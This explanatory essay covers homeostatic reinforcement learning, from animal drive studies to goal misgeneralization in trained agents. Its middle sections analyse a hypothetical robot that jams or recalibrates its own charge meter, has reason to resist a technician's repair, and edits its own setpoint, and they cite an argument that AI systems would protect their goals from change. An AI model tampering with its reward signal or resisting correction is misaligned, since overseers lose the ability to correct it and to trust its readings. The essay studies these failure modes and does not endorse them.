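Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin, a calorie-free sweetener, in the same way as the dead pad. They suggest that its taste leads animals to overestimate how much it will reduce their drive, but they don't simulate this. The explanation works only if the estimate stays wrong, and some evidence suggests that animals correct their estimates for sweet tastes. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) cite a study of mice drinking sucrose, in which a taste triggered dopamine release only if the mice had learned to associate it with nutrition. They infer that long experience with a sweetener would remove the association. A sweetener that stays attractive for months would then need another explanation, such as real sugar elsewhere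 in the diet that keeps the estimate high.

Rich food differs from saccharin because it contains calories. Keramati and Gutkin model it with the bonus T described earlier. They started simulated agents 50 units below the setpoint. Agents with normal food settled at the setpoint, while agents whose food had the same calories plus the bonus ate more and settled above it. Given both foods, the agents preferred the one with the bonus and again settled above the setpoint. They stopped climbing because each helping pushed the internal state further past the setpoint, until the penalty for the excess outweighed the bonus. Saccharin doesn't change the internal state, so no such penalty builds up.

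Salt allows a cleaner test, because lithium chloride tastes like table salt (sodium chloride) but can't replace lost sodium. Rats that are short of sodium eagerly drink strong salt solutions they normally avoid. They like lithium chloride just as much, and mostly ignore potassium chloride, which tastes different.

Duriez and colleagues gave simulated rats an estimate K̂ that changes with experience. After each drink, the estimate moves a fraction ε of the way towards the true effect:

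K̂ ← K̂ + ε(K − K̂)

Sodium and lithium both taste salty, so the simulated rats use one estimate for both, which starts above zero. When the rats could choose between sodium and potassium, this estimate approached the true value of a lick of sodium. When they could choose between sodium and lithium, it settled at about half the true value, because about half of their salty licks contained no sodium. These rats still reached their setpoint, but they took longer and drank more to get there. They were also slightly more likely to drink sodium once they had enough, since the halved estimate made the excess look smaller. When they could get only lithium, the estimate fell nearly to zero within 25 simulated minutes, and they largely stopped drinking it.

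Testing those predictions in live rats would be complicated because lithium also makes rats ill, which the model leaves out. Duriez and colleagues compared the model with existing data on dopamine, a chemical messenger. Many neuroscientists interpret its brief bursts as a *reward prediction error*, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In rats short of sodium, salt placed in the mouth triggers a burst that shrinks over ten infusions. Lithium also triggers a burst, but potassium doesn't. The model's prediction errors follow the same pattern. Part of this agreement is built in, because the researchers tuned the model to match the rats' dislike of potassium and gave sodium and lithium the same starting estimate. Each comparison also used only five or six rats, so finding no significant difference between the model and the animals is weak support for the model.

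Thirst has a similar effect on the response to water. *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning* describes a fast rise in dopamine when thirsty mice got water, and a much smaller one in sated mice. The speed suggests that the brain judges the water's value by its feel on the tongue, long before any of it reaches the blood.

### How a mouse learns which drink works

The rule in the sodium model needs the true effect K, which arrives late. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, found a signal in mice that could supply K. They recorded from midbrain dopamine neurons while thirsty mice drank for five minutes. As expected, some of the neurons (22%) fired along with the licking. About ten minutes after the mice began to drink, when the bottle was gone, a second wave of activity involved 39% of the neurons. Drinking strong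 salt water produced only the first wave. Water sent directly into the stomach produced the delayed activity, which tracked the concentration of the blood.

Grove and colleagues tested whether mice learn from this signal by pairing two flavoured drinks with different stomach infusions. Each lick of one drink triggered an infusion of the same volume of water, and each lick of the other triggered an infusion of saline. Only the first drink rehydrated the mice, and they couldn't tell this from the taste. After three one-hour training sessions with each flavour, the mice strongly preferred the one that had come with water, even in a test without infusions.

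In a further version, the mice could drink for only the first 10 minutes of each session. The researchers then silenced the dopamine neurons from minute 10 to minute 60, which removed their response to rehydration but left their response to taste intact. Unlike control mice, these mice learned no preference, so the late dopamine activity is necessary for learning what a drink does. The experiment doesn't establish that the brain uses the sodium model's update rule, or any running estimate that resembles K̂.

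The infusions worked here because each one came with a flavour, so the mice could link the delayed effect to a flavour they had just tasted. Earlier attempts to train animals with stomach infusions alone had failed, as McFarland's fistula experiment did.

### When correction would rescue a robot

If the robot at the dead pad updates its estimate after every visit with ε = 0.1, each visit cuts the estimate by a tenth. After 22 visits the estimate has fallen from 10 to about 1, and the pad has lost most of its appeal. But if each visit takes two minutes, the robot has used 44 units of charge by then, so a robot that started with 40 will already have run out. Faster updating would help here, but it would also make the estimate fluctuate more when pads are merely unreliable.

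The robot also has to tell the pads apart. If half the pads in a building are dead and working and dead pads look the same, its estimate settles near 5, as the simulated rats' estimate did with sodium and lithium. That is tolerable as long as the robot visits enough working pads, but it will keep wasting visits on dead ones.

Underestimates are harder to correct than overestimates. If a few bad visits lower the estimate for a good pad to zero, the robot has no reason to return, so it won't get the evidence that would raise the estimate unless it occasionally explores at random.

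Correction does not remove a constant offset b in the meter. The robot measures K by subtracting the reading before charging from the reading after, so b cancels out. Its estimates for every pad can become perfectly accurate while its true charge stays b units away from the setpoint.

Correction also fails if the measurement is a forecast. Suppose the meter adds 10 units for each docking and subtracts 1 a minute, without measuring the battery. At a dead pad the reading still rises by the expected 10 units, so the error is zero and the robot learns nothing. The mice in the sham-drinking experiment avoided this problem because some part of the brain evidently received signals from the body that contradicted the forecast. An artificial agent needs a comparable source, such as a voltmeter, and it must still be learning when conditions change. A frozen policy will keep treating a dead pad as a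 live one unless it can use its memory of recent visits.

A designer could drop the forecast and base reward on the measured change in charge. A visit to a dead charging pad would then earn nothing, but the reward might arrive late and would depend entirely on the meter.

### A robot that can adjust its own meter

Suppose the robot can also recalibrate its meter, and its reward is the reduction in drive calculated from the reading. With a squared drive, turning the reading up from 60 to 100 earns 1,600 at once. Charging from 60 to 100 at four working pads earns 700, 500, 300 and 100, which comes to only 1,466 when discounted at γ = 0.9. And if the robot can jam the meter at 100, the reading never falls, so the robot doesn't have to recharge to keep it there.

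The equivalence result does not prevent this, because when applied to the reading, it implies that the best policy keeps the *reading* as close to 100 as possible, and jamming the meter does this better than charging. The battery eventually runs flat, but the robot loses no reward as a result. Once the reading is 100, the robot can receive at most zero further reward, and it also receives zero after it shuts down, unless the designer has added a separate penalty. If the robot could access H\*, rewriting it to match the current charge would work just as well.

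A bounded drive limits how far the robot would tamper with its meter. It has no reason to push the reading beyond 100, because that would raise the drive, whereas a robot rewarded for every unit on the meter would keep turning it up without end. But the robot still has a reason to keep its meter jammed, because if a technician repaired it, the reading would drop to the true charge and the robot would incur a large penalty.

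Mice will work to change a thirst signal without getting any water. In *The Forebrain Thirst Circuit Drives Drinking through Negative Reinforcement*, Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues (2017) used light to stimulate thirst-promoting neurons in three connected brain regions. For each region, the mice learned to press a lever that paused the stimulation rather than one that did nothing. They pressed it about 850 times for the median preoptic nucleus and between 130 and 170 times for the other two regions. Leib and colleagues interpret this as drive reduction. The result bears on the question Hull kept changing his mind about, since the signal fell while the need for water stayed the same. It isn't quite tampering, though, because the experimenters had created a false thirst signal, and switching it off made the mouse's reading more accurate.

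In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, experimenters stimulated hunger-promoting neurons in mice before food was available. The mice later preferred the food that had followed the stimulation, and would overeat it after a single pairing. This suggests that hunger neurons can make food more attractive even after they stop firing, so eating is probably rewarding not only because it relieves an unpleasant signal.

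Whether the robot benefits from jamming its own meter depends on the source of its reward. If the reward comes from a voltmeter the robot can't reach, jamming earns nothing and removes information the policy needs to decide when to charge. If the reward comes from the robot's own meter, jamming is the best policy available, but the robot might still never learn it. A model-free learner has to try jamming by chance during training before it can assign it a high value, whereas a model-based learner whose model captures how the meter works could predict the reward without trying it.

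## Can the setpoint itself move?

A robot that misreads its charge can hold the wrong level even though the target in its reward function stays at 100. In other systems, the target itself changes. Animals raise or lower some of their targets with the season or during an infection, and repeated drug use may raise one. In some simulations, evolution changes the reward function between generations. An agent with access to its own code could also change its target directly.

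### Fever, hibernation and allostasis

Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the word "allostasis" in 1988 for the idea that the body predicts its needs and adjusts its targets to suit them. Only the adjustment requires a moving setpoint, since the anticipation described earlier works with a fixed one. Keramati and Gutkin also distinguish their model from allostatic theory, which they describe as treating anticipation as a reflex. An animal in their model can learn a new action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold.

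Fever is good evidence that a setpoint can move. An infected mammal may shiver at a normal body temperature, as if it were cold, until it has warmed up. Desert iguanas control their temperature by moving between warm and cool places. In the 1970s Matthew Kluger and colleagues found that infected iguanas chose warmer places and ended up about 2°C hotter. An animal that had merely lost control of its temperature would have no reason to seek out heat.

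Yoshida and colleagues explain fever without a new setpoint, proposing that a higher temperature helps return immune signals to normal. Cooling the animal wouldn't distinguish this from a true change of setpoint, since the animal would warm itself up again in either case. Aspirin brings down a fever but hardly affects a normal temperature, because it blocks production of a chemical messenger that acts on the brain's temperature control. This hints that fever comes from a dedicated signal for shifting the setpoint rather than a plan the animal has learned.

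Hibernating ground squirrels still regulate their temperature, even though they can cool to within a few degrees of freezing. Craig Heller and colleagues showed this in the 1970s by cooling the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates temperature, with an implanted probe. Even in deep hibernation, the squirrels produced extra heat once the probe was cold enough. The threshold for this response had fallen as they entered hibernation.

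In both cases the target moves, but the rule that moves it can stay fixed. A robot could have such a rule too, like the routine that raises H\* to 115 before a power cut. In a new building, the routine works only if its trigger still predicts power cuts. If the same signal now occurs when the cleaners arrive each evening, the robot will overcharge every evening.

### Does body weight have a setpoint?

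Many adults stay at roughly the same weight for years, and people who lose weight by dieting often regain it. One explanation is that the body defends a setpoint for fat. Another is that weight settles where energy intake and expenditure balance, without any stored target.

To see how the second explanation could work, suppose a robot takes in 2 units of charge a minute, however full its battery is, and the battery leaks 2% of its charge a minute. At 100 units, gain and loss are equal. At 80 the battery loses only 1.6 units a minute, so the charge rises, and at 120 it loses 2.4, so the charge falls. The robot returns to 100 after every disturbance, although nothing in it compares the charge with a target.

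To establish a setpoint, an observer therefore has to push a quantity away and check both that it returns and that the agent changes what it does. A robot defending a charge of 100 would dock more often after its battery was drained, and would stay longer at pads that delivered 10% less. The leaky robot would do neither, and its charge would settle at 90 with the weaker pads.

By this test, the evidence on body weight is mixed. In 1995 Rudolph Leibel and colleagues reported that people kept below their usual weight burned less energy per kilogram of lean tissue, and people kept above it burned more, which suggests that the body actively defends its weight. But average weights have risen in many countries within a few decades, so if there is a setpoint, either the body defends it weakly or it has moved. John Speakman and others have proposed a compromise, closer to Cannon's ranges than to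 a thermostat, in which the body resists only when weight passes an upper or lower limit, and weight drifts with the environment in between.

### A setpoint that rises with use

*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) models a rat that regulates an internal variable, probably related to the effects of dopamine. Cocaine raises both this variable and its setpoint. Each lever press delivers an infusion over 4 seconds, after which the lever does nothing for 20 seconds. The rat plans ahead by predicting the dose each action will bring and how much that dose will reduce its drive.

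At the start of a session the variable is at 0 and the setpoint is at 100. The rat presses as fast as it can until the variable reaches the setpoint, then settles into a steady rate that replaces the drug its body clears. Each infusion raises the setpoint slightly, by an amount that depends on the dose, and time without cocaine lowers it. The setpoint can range from 100 to 200. The body clears more of the drug per hour when the concentration is higher, so a rat with a higher setpoint needs more infusions to stay at it.

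Whether intake escalates depends on whether the setpoint recovers between sessions. In the simulations, the rise and the recovery cancel out at 3 hours of access a day. To see what this implies, suppose that both happen at constant rates. Three hours of access then offset 21 hours without the drug, so the setpoint must rise seven times as fast as it falls. If it falls by 0.1 units an hour, the daily changes are as follows:

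| Access per day | Rise | Possible recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.7 | 2.3 | Returns to its starting level |
| 3 hours | 2.1 | 2.1 | Stays where it is |
| 6 hours | 4.2 | 1.8 | Rises by 2.4 |
| 12 hours | 8.4 | 1.2 | Rises by 7.2 |

This pattern fits experiments in which rats with 1 hour of access a day kept their intake low and stable, while rats with 6 hours took more and more. It also fits a later finding that escalation requires a minimum session length and is faster in longer sessions. When rats with escalated intake went back to 1 hour a day, their intake gradually declined. In the model, this happens because the setpoint slowly recovers. All the simulations used the same parameter values.

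In the model, behaviour can also stop while the setpoint remains high. After 25 days of 6-hour access to cocaine, the simulated rats spent ten days with a lever that delivered nothing, and received injections of the drug to prompt them to press it. They eventually stopped pressing because they learned that the lever no longer worked, but their setpoint was still raised. Keramati and colleagues predict that if the lever started working again, intake would return to its escalated level within a single 6-hour session.

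They tested two other predictions in real rats. Across 17 rats, those that started taking cocaine at lower doses reached higher maximum infusion rates, as expected if some rats have higher setpoints than others. In a separate experiment, 21 rats had their dose cut from 1 to 0.125 milligrams per infusion partway through a session. The rats responded with a short burst, and the first two intervals between infusions were shorter than the later ones.

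Neither result requires the setpoint to move. Setpoints that differ between rats are enough to explain the first, and Keramati and Gutkin's simulation produces the same kind of burst with a constant setpoint. The evidence for movement is the escalation and the slow recovery, which the model was originally meant to explain.

The escalation can also be explained without a change in setpoint. Keramati and colleagues suggest that the rat may regulate the activity of neurons that respond to dopamine, rather than dopamine itself, and that long-term cocaine use may dampen this activity. The rat would then need more dopamine to restore the same activity. Its setpoint would have risen in terms of dopamine but not in terms of neural activity, and the change looks more like reduced sensitivity to dopamine. The biology is still uncertain. People with cocaine addiction have fewer available D2 dopamine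 receptors, but studies of rats after escalation haven't consistently found the same reduction.

The model also assumes that a rat has a deficit before its first dose, since otherwise cocaine would not reduce its drive. Most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine, which Keramati and colleagues tentatively attribute to their unstimulating cages. They acknowledge that no one has an objective measure of this deficit apart from the drug-taking.

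A bounded drive limits how much a robot consumes, but a setpoint that rises with consumption would undermine that limit. Suppose each unit of charge taken in raises the setpoint, H\*, by 0.1 units, and nothing lowers it. A robot that starts at 100 and loses 1 unit a minute must take in about 1.11 units a minute to stay at its setpoint. After seven and a half hours, H\* passes 150, the most the battery can hold, and the robot can no longer satisfy its need. Its drive still has a minimum of zero, but the charge needed to reach that minimum keeps rising. The cocaine model avoids this by capping the setpoint at 200, which Keramati and colleagues did because biological variables can't become infinite. A robot's designer would have to add a cap to the code.

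### Rewards that evolve

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a population whose rewards could change without a designer's rule for changing them. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe how it worked. Agents moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places, and could reproduce once they had stored enough energy. Each agent inherited two neural networks:

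- An **evaluation network** scored the agent's situation, including its energy level. Its weights stayed the same throughout the agent's life.
- An **action network** chose the agent's moves. Its initial weights were inherited, but it learned from the change in the score between one step and the next.

If the score were the negative of the drive, this change would be the drive-reduction reward. But Ackley and Littman didn't specify what the score should favour. Agents that survived long enough to reproduce passed their weights on to their offspring, with random mutations.

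A setpoint in the usual sense probably couldn't evolve in this design. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and describe its evaluation network as single-layer. Such a network gives the energy level one weight, so the score can rise or fall with energy but can't peak at an intermediate level. Evolution could produce a preference for more energy, but not for 100 units over both 80 and 120.

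In early generations, the genes for evaluating food varied little across the population, while those for the initial response to food varied more. Later, the pattern unexpectedly reversed. Ackley and Littman argued that early agents had to learn to approach food, so they needed a reliable evaluation to learn from. Once agents were born with a tendency to approach food, mutations in the evaluation did less harm. This is a version of the *Baldwin effect*, in which learning helps a population survive until evolution makes the learned behaviour innate.

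If the explanation is right, a population can behave well while its inherited goals deteriorate. The damage might become visible only when a new environment forces the agents to learn again.

The evidence for this is thin. Mitchell and Forrest caution that the effect had not been fully analysed and that its strength had not been measured. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo criticise the original work for leaving out learning rates and statistical tests, though their 4,000 trials per condition broadly support the original ranking of the neural agents. Populations that both learned and evolved lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone, 837 for evolution alone and 864 for agents that moved at random. But the trials stopped at 2,000 steps and compared survival times, so they don't show what happens to inherited evaluations over many generations.

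*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) provides some independent support. In its simulations, evolved rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal foods, and an excessive food supply stopped evolution altogether. Selection seems to keep a reward stable only when survival depends on it. Even then, the best reward may keep changing. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when agents evolve together, the behaviour of some affects the fitness of others, so their rewards have no clear fixed point to converge to.

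A designer can also search for a reward function directly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, compared many candidates by letting agents learn from each one and measuring the agents' fitness. In one grid world, fitness counted only the time an agent spent without hunger, but the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The best reward functions depended on thirst as well as hunger.

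Each agent kept the same reward function for life, so this wasn't drift within an agent. But it does mean the reward that best achieves a designer's aim can differ from that aim. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, describes how such a difference can help an agent with limited computing resources.

### Would an agent edit its own setpoint?

Suppose a robot can rewrite H\*. Its charge is 60, its setpoint is 100 and its drive is the plain distance between them. Pads deliver 10 units a step, γ is 0.9, and we can ignore the drain for now. The robot can charge to 100 in four steps, or it can set H\* to 60 and stay where it is. The better choice depends on which setpoint it uses to score the future:

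| Setpoint used for scoring | Total reward for charging | Total reward for editing |
|---|---|---|
| The one in force at each step | 34.39 | 40 |
| The present one, 100 | 34.39 | 0 |

With the first method, the edit removes the whole drive at once, but with the second, the robot will still be 40 units short after the edit, so it gains nothing. In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues drew a similar distinction for agents in general. Agents that score the future by whatever goal they will have then tend to adopt goals that are trivial to satisfy. Agents that score it by their present goal have reason to keep that goal, provided they understand what an edit would do.

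If the battery drains, the robot still has to work after a single edit to H\*, because it must keep its charge at 60. To avoid all effort, it would have to keep rewriting H\* or replace it with a rule that copies the current charge. Its drive would then stay at zero while the battery ran flat. The robot would still have an accurate reading of its charge, which it would lose by jamming the meter.

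How a robot learns affects which method it uses. A model-free learner responds to the rewards it receives. After an edit, the new setpoint determines those rewards, so the robot can learn to edit H\* just as it can learn to jam its meter. A planner that applies its current drive function to predicted charge levels has a reason not to make the edit.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-directed AI systems would generally try to protect their goals, since a future version with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Applied to a setpoint, this argument assumes, among other things, that the agent scores outcomes by its present target and foresees that changing the setpoint will affect its behaviour. The simulated rats in the cocaine model predict how a dose will reduce their drive, but the description of their planning doesn't include the later rise in their setpoint,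 so they could raise it without choosing to.

The agent's behaviour must also depend on the setpoint. A robot with a frozen policy that observes only the raw charge would behave the same way if its setpoint changed, so it has no reason to protect it. And the agent must care about the period after the change. If it discounts the future, this is less likely the further off that period is.

A bounded drive also limits how much the agent would give up to prevent an edit. If a robot at its setpoint of 100 expects an edit to lower the setpoint to 80, it can lose at most 20 units of total reward as measured by its current setpoint, however close γ is to 1. By contrast, a robot that collects one unit per step and earns one point for each would lose about 100 points at γ = 0.99 if an edit made it stop collecting, and about 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

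Finally, the edit must make things worse by the present standard, but some edits make them better. In cold weather, the robot described earlier settles 5 units below its setpoint. If its policy responds to the difference between its charge and H\*, raising H\* to 105 would bring its charge to the original target of 100. But if the robot then judges itself by the new setpoint, it is 5 units short again and has a reason to raise H\* to 110. Each edit makes sense by the setpoint in force at the time, but the setpoint keeps rising until the battery is full. A robot that foresaw this could refuse the first edit, or keep a separate copy of the original 100 and judge all later edits by that.

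## Does a trained policy pursue the setpoint or something that went with it in training?

Suppose an agent has to keep an internal level near 100. Every training episode starts with the level at 50 and five food pellets within reach, each of which adds 10. The agent learns to eat all five, which brings the level to 100 and earns the most reward possible. It may have learned to eat until its level reaches 100, to eat five pellets, or to eat everything it can find. All three would produce the same behavior and the same reward in training.

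Suppose the trained agent now starts at 50 in a room with ten pellets worth 25 each. If it eats until it reaches 100, it stops after two. If it eats five, it ends at 175, and if it eats all ten, it ends at 300. When drive is the plain distance from the setpoint, the total rewards without discounting are 50, −25 and −150. The agent had no such differences to learn from during training.

More variety in training helps only if it separates the rules. The table gives the level at which each rule would leave the agent:

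| Training episode | Eat until 100 | Eat five | Eat everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 50, five pellets of 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Starts at 30, five pellets of 10 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Starts at 50, eight pellets of 10 | 100 | 100 | 130 |
| Starts at 70, five pellets of 10 | 100 | 120 | 120 |

Starting the agent at 30 doesn't distinguish one that pursues its setpoint from one that eats everything or always eats five pellets, because the food runs out before the agent reaches the setpoint. Adding extra pellets distinguishes the agent that eats everything, and starting at 70 distinguishes both. Both of these episodes contain enough food to take the agent above its setpoint.

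### Training that stays below the setpoint

A designer could easily leave such episodes out, for instance by making food scarce so that the agent learns to forage well. If the level also drains constantly, it may never pass 100 during training. The penalty for excess would still be in the formula, but the agent would never receive it, so training wouldn't test whether the agent stops eating when full.

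When drive is the plain distance, the rewards in such training contain no information about the setpoint. A pellet gives a reward of 10 whether the level is 50 or 90, and it would give the same reward if H\* were 1,000 instead of 100. No learning algorithm could infer from these rewards that the setpoint is 100, or even that there is a limit.

With a squared drive, the rewards do carry information about the setpoint. The five pellets then earn 900, 700, 500, 300 and 100, so continuing the series gives −100 for a sixth. A network that predicts rewards might extend this trend correctly. But a policy can earn full reward in training by ignoring its internal state and always eating, because eating was the best action at every level it encountered. Showing the agent its distance from the setpoint doesn't solve this either, because training included only shortfalls and so didn't shape its response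 to a surplus.

A model-based learner that applies the drive formula to predicted levels could still foresee the penalty for a sixth pellet.

Rats seem to have a similar gap. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, review experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. When the rats were no longer hungry, they pressed less only after they had eaten that food while full. Likewise, rats that learned to press while full did not press more when they were first tested hungry. Burton and Balleine conclude that a rat has to learn what a food is worth in each state by eating it in that state. This applies to actions the rat performs to get their outcome, whereas habits and responses to cues that signal food change with hunger immediately. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) also gives learning a key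 role in how an animal knows when an outcome is desirable.

In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024), eight rats pressed less for food pellets right after a 30-minute meal, whether they had eaten those pellets or ordinary chow. Pressing still earned pellets during the test, so the rats could discover the pellets' lower value as they went along. A frozen policy can't do that, so the experiment may not be the counterexample it appears to be.

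### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent that eats five large pellets and ends at a level of 175 shows goal misgeneralization. The reward formula penalises that level heavily, so it isn't at fault.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough that the agent's skills still work in the new environment. There must also be a *proxy*, another goal that goes with the intended one in training but not in the new environment. Neither condition determines which goal the agent learns. The researchers expect it to learn a proxy when the proxy is simpler to learn or gives more frequent feedback. Eating whenever there is food is simpler than eating until the internal level reaches 100, because the agent doesn't have to read that level.

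The same paper offers a way to check whether an agent is pursuing any goal, by comparing two explanations of its path: that the agent is heading for some destination, or that it is following a fixed rule that turns whatever is in front of it into a move. Goal misgeneralization means that reward is low and the destination explanation fits better. In a small grid world, the researchers generated paths that led to the goal's old position, and the destination explanation had a calculated probability of 99.99%. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figure was 7%. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

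*Goal Misgeneralization* uses a looser criterion. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it achieves that goal well, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally. In this sense, an agent can pursue "eat five" without counting.

A few training episodes that separate the true goal from a proxy may not be enough to stop an agent from pursuing the proxy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove this for a general case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If the total reward in each episode is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that follows the proxy loses at most 1 in each episode where the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour. If those episodes make up a share α of training, the agent loses at most α on average. Training is imperfect, so suppose it accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best.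 If α is no larger than ε, it can accept a policy that follows the proxy everywhere.

In the pellet example, suppose 1% of episodes start at 70. An agent that always eats five loses 20 points in those episodes and nothing in the rest. Its average reward is 49.6 instead of 49.8, and training could easily fail to correct such a small difference. The proof shows only that the wrong goal is possible, not which goal a particular network will tend to learn.

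### Coins, cheese and keys

The experimental evidence goes back to 2022, when *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* described agents trained on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and skilfully navigated to the right-hand end. They did this much less often when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

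These agents still picked up many coins, because the coins lay in their way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. A success rate can therefore overstate how well an agent has learned the intended goal. Similarly, a homeostatic agent in a room with just enough food will end near its setpoint whatever rule it follows.

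The 2022 agents consisted of a policy and a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let agents walk through the wall at the end, the policy went through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy and critic had learned different proxies. If this also happens in homeostatic agents, finding the internal state that the critic values most would not reliably reveal the state that the policy will maintain.

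A maze experiment tested which of two visual features an agent had learned to follow. In training, the reward was always at a yellow diagonal line. In the test, given a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so the preference came from the network and the learning algorithm.

The experiment closest to the pellet example is Keys and Chests. The agent moved through a maze collecting keys, each of which could open one chest, and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the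 keys shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

Keys were too scarce here to reveal the limit on how many were useful, just as scarce food can hide a setpoint. A surplus key delays the next reward, while a surplus pellet reduces it, but neither effect changes a frozen policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt this game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels failed until about 10% of them had plentiful keys. A maze where the cheese usually lay in one corner also needed about 10% of levels to break the pattern, while one where the cheese usually lay on a dish needed only 1%. The 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold, and a designer who relies on broader training can't know in advance how much is needed.

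### When the need ends

Keys and Chests changed the supply, but in a grid world from *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent's need disappears. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. Shields earn no points, so the agent should ignore them once the monsters are gone.

Some agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. They adjusted somewhat to the monsters' absence, but still collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 100-step episodes. The agents with longer training episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved correctly.

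The result was a matter of degree, and a setpoint might behave similarly. An agent that has never been full might eat somewhat less once it is full, but not stop.

An agent can also bring about the new conditions itself. In another grid world from the same paper, an agent got one point for each tree it chopped down. The chance of a new tree appearing at each step was about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned it more points. Once it became skilful, it cut down the whole forest and then got almost no points for a long time. It was still learning, so it eventually began to leave trees standing when few remained. When the researchers lowered the one-in-a-million chance to zero, the forest never recovered.

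A poor forager is in the same position as the clumsy woodcutter. While it can't find enough food to reach its setpoint, improvement always means eating more. Once it forages well enough to overshoot, its own progress has put it in a new situation. If it is still learning, the penalty for excess can correct it, provided the excess isn't fatal. If training ends just before that point, the agent will be an excellent forager that has never had enough food to reach its setpoint.

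An agent that can observe its own reward may still pursue the wrong goal. The same paper describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose the wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its past rewards. A homeostatic agent could likewise observe its drive rising with every pellet and continue to eat.

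The sphere-visiting agent came from another project, but the researchers designed many of their other examples to show the failure. They acknowledge that these examples are a poor guide to how often the failure occurs.

### How earlier goals survive later training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem more systematically. Their agents moved around small mazes, each containing an object such as a blue diamond or a red cross. Reaching the object earned one point and ended the episode, and every other step subtracted 0.1. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on a single object each, then trained copies of them on a second object, which added 96 agents for a total of 108.

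Brown and Young tested what the agents had learned to pursue by putting each one in mazes with two objects and recording which it reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no training goal had. Each of the 276 possible pairs was a separate test environment, with 100 episodes in each.

The agents' preferences between unfamiliar pairs of objects were surprisingly consistent, since nothing in training required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with the difference between two scores determining how likely the agent is to choose one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object 89.73% of the time. This figure covers all of the almost 300 agents, including others that trained with a second, unrewarded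 object in the maze.

Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour, contrary to the earlier result with the yellow gem, but which feature mattered more also depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross mostly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly sought red things. It is therefore risky to generalise about which feature a network will follow, even among agents that all learn from images.

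Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the shared feature gained value and the new one gained less than it otherwise would have. An agent that went from a red diamond to a red cross valued red more than before, but never came to value crosses nearly as much as an agent that trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences a lot when the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they shared none.

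Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It describes each agent by ten numbers, which a matrix converts into a value for each colour and shape. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and the predicted probability that an agent alone with the object will reach it is p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). To simulate a stage of training, the method adjusts the ten numbers step by step to increase

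J = p + τh(p)

where h(p) measures how uncertain the outcome is and τ sets the weight of that uncertainty. The second term stops p from rising all the way to 1. The adjustment ends when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, and the next stage starts from wherever the last one finished.

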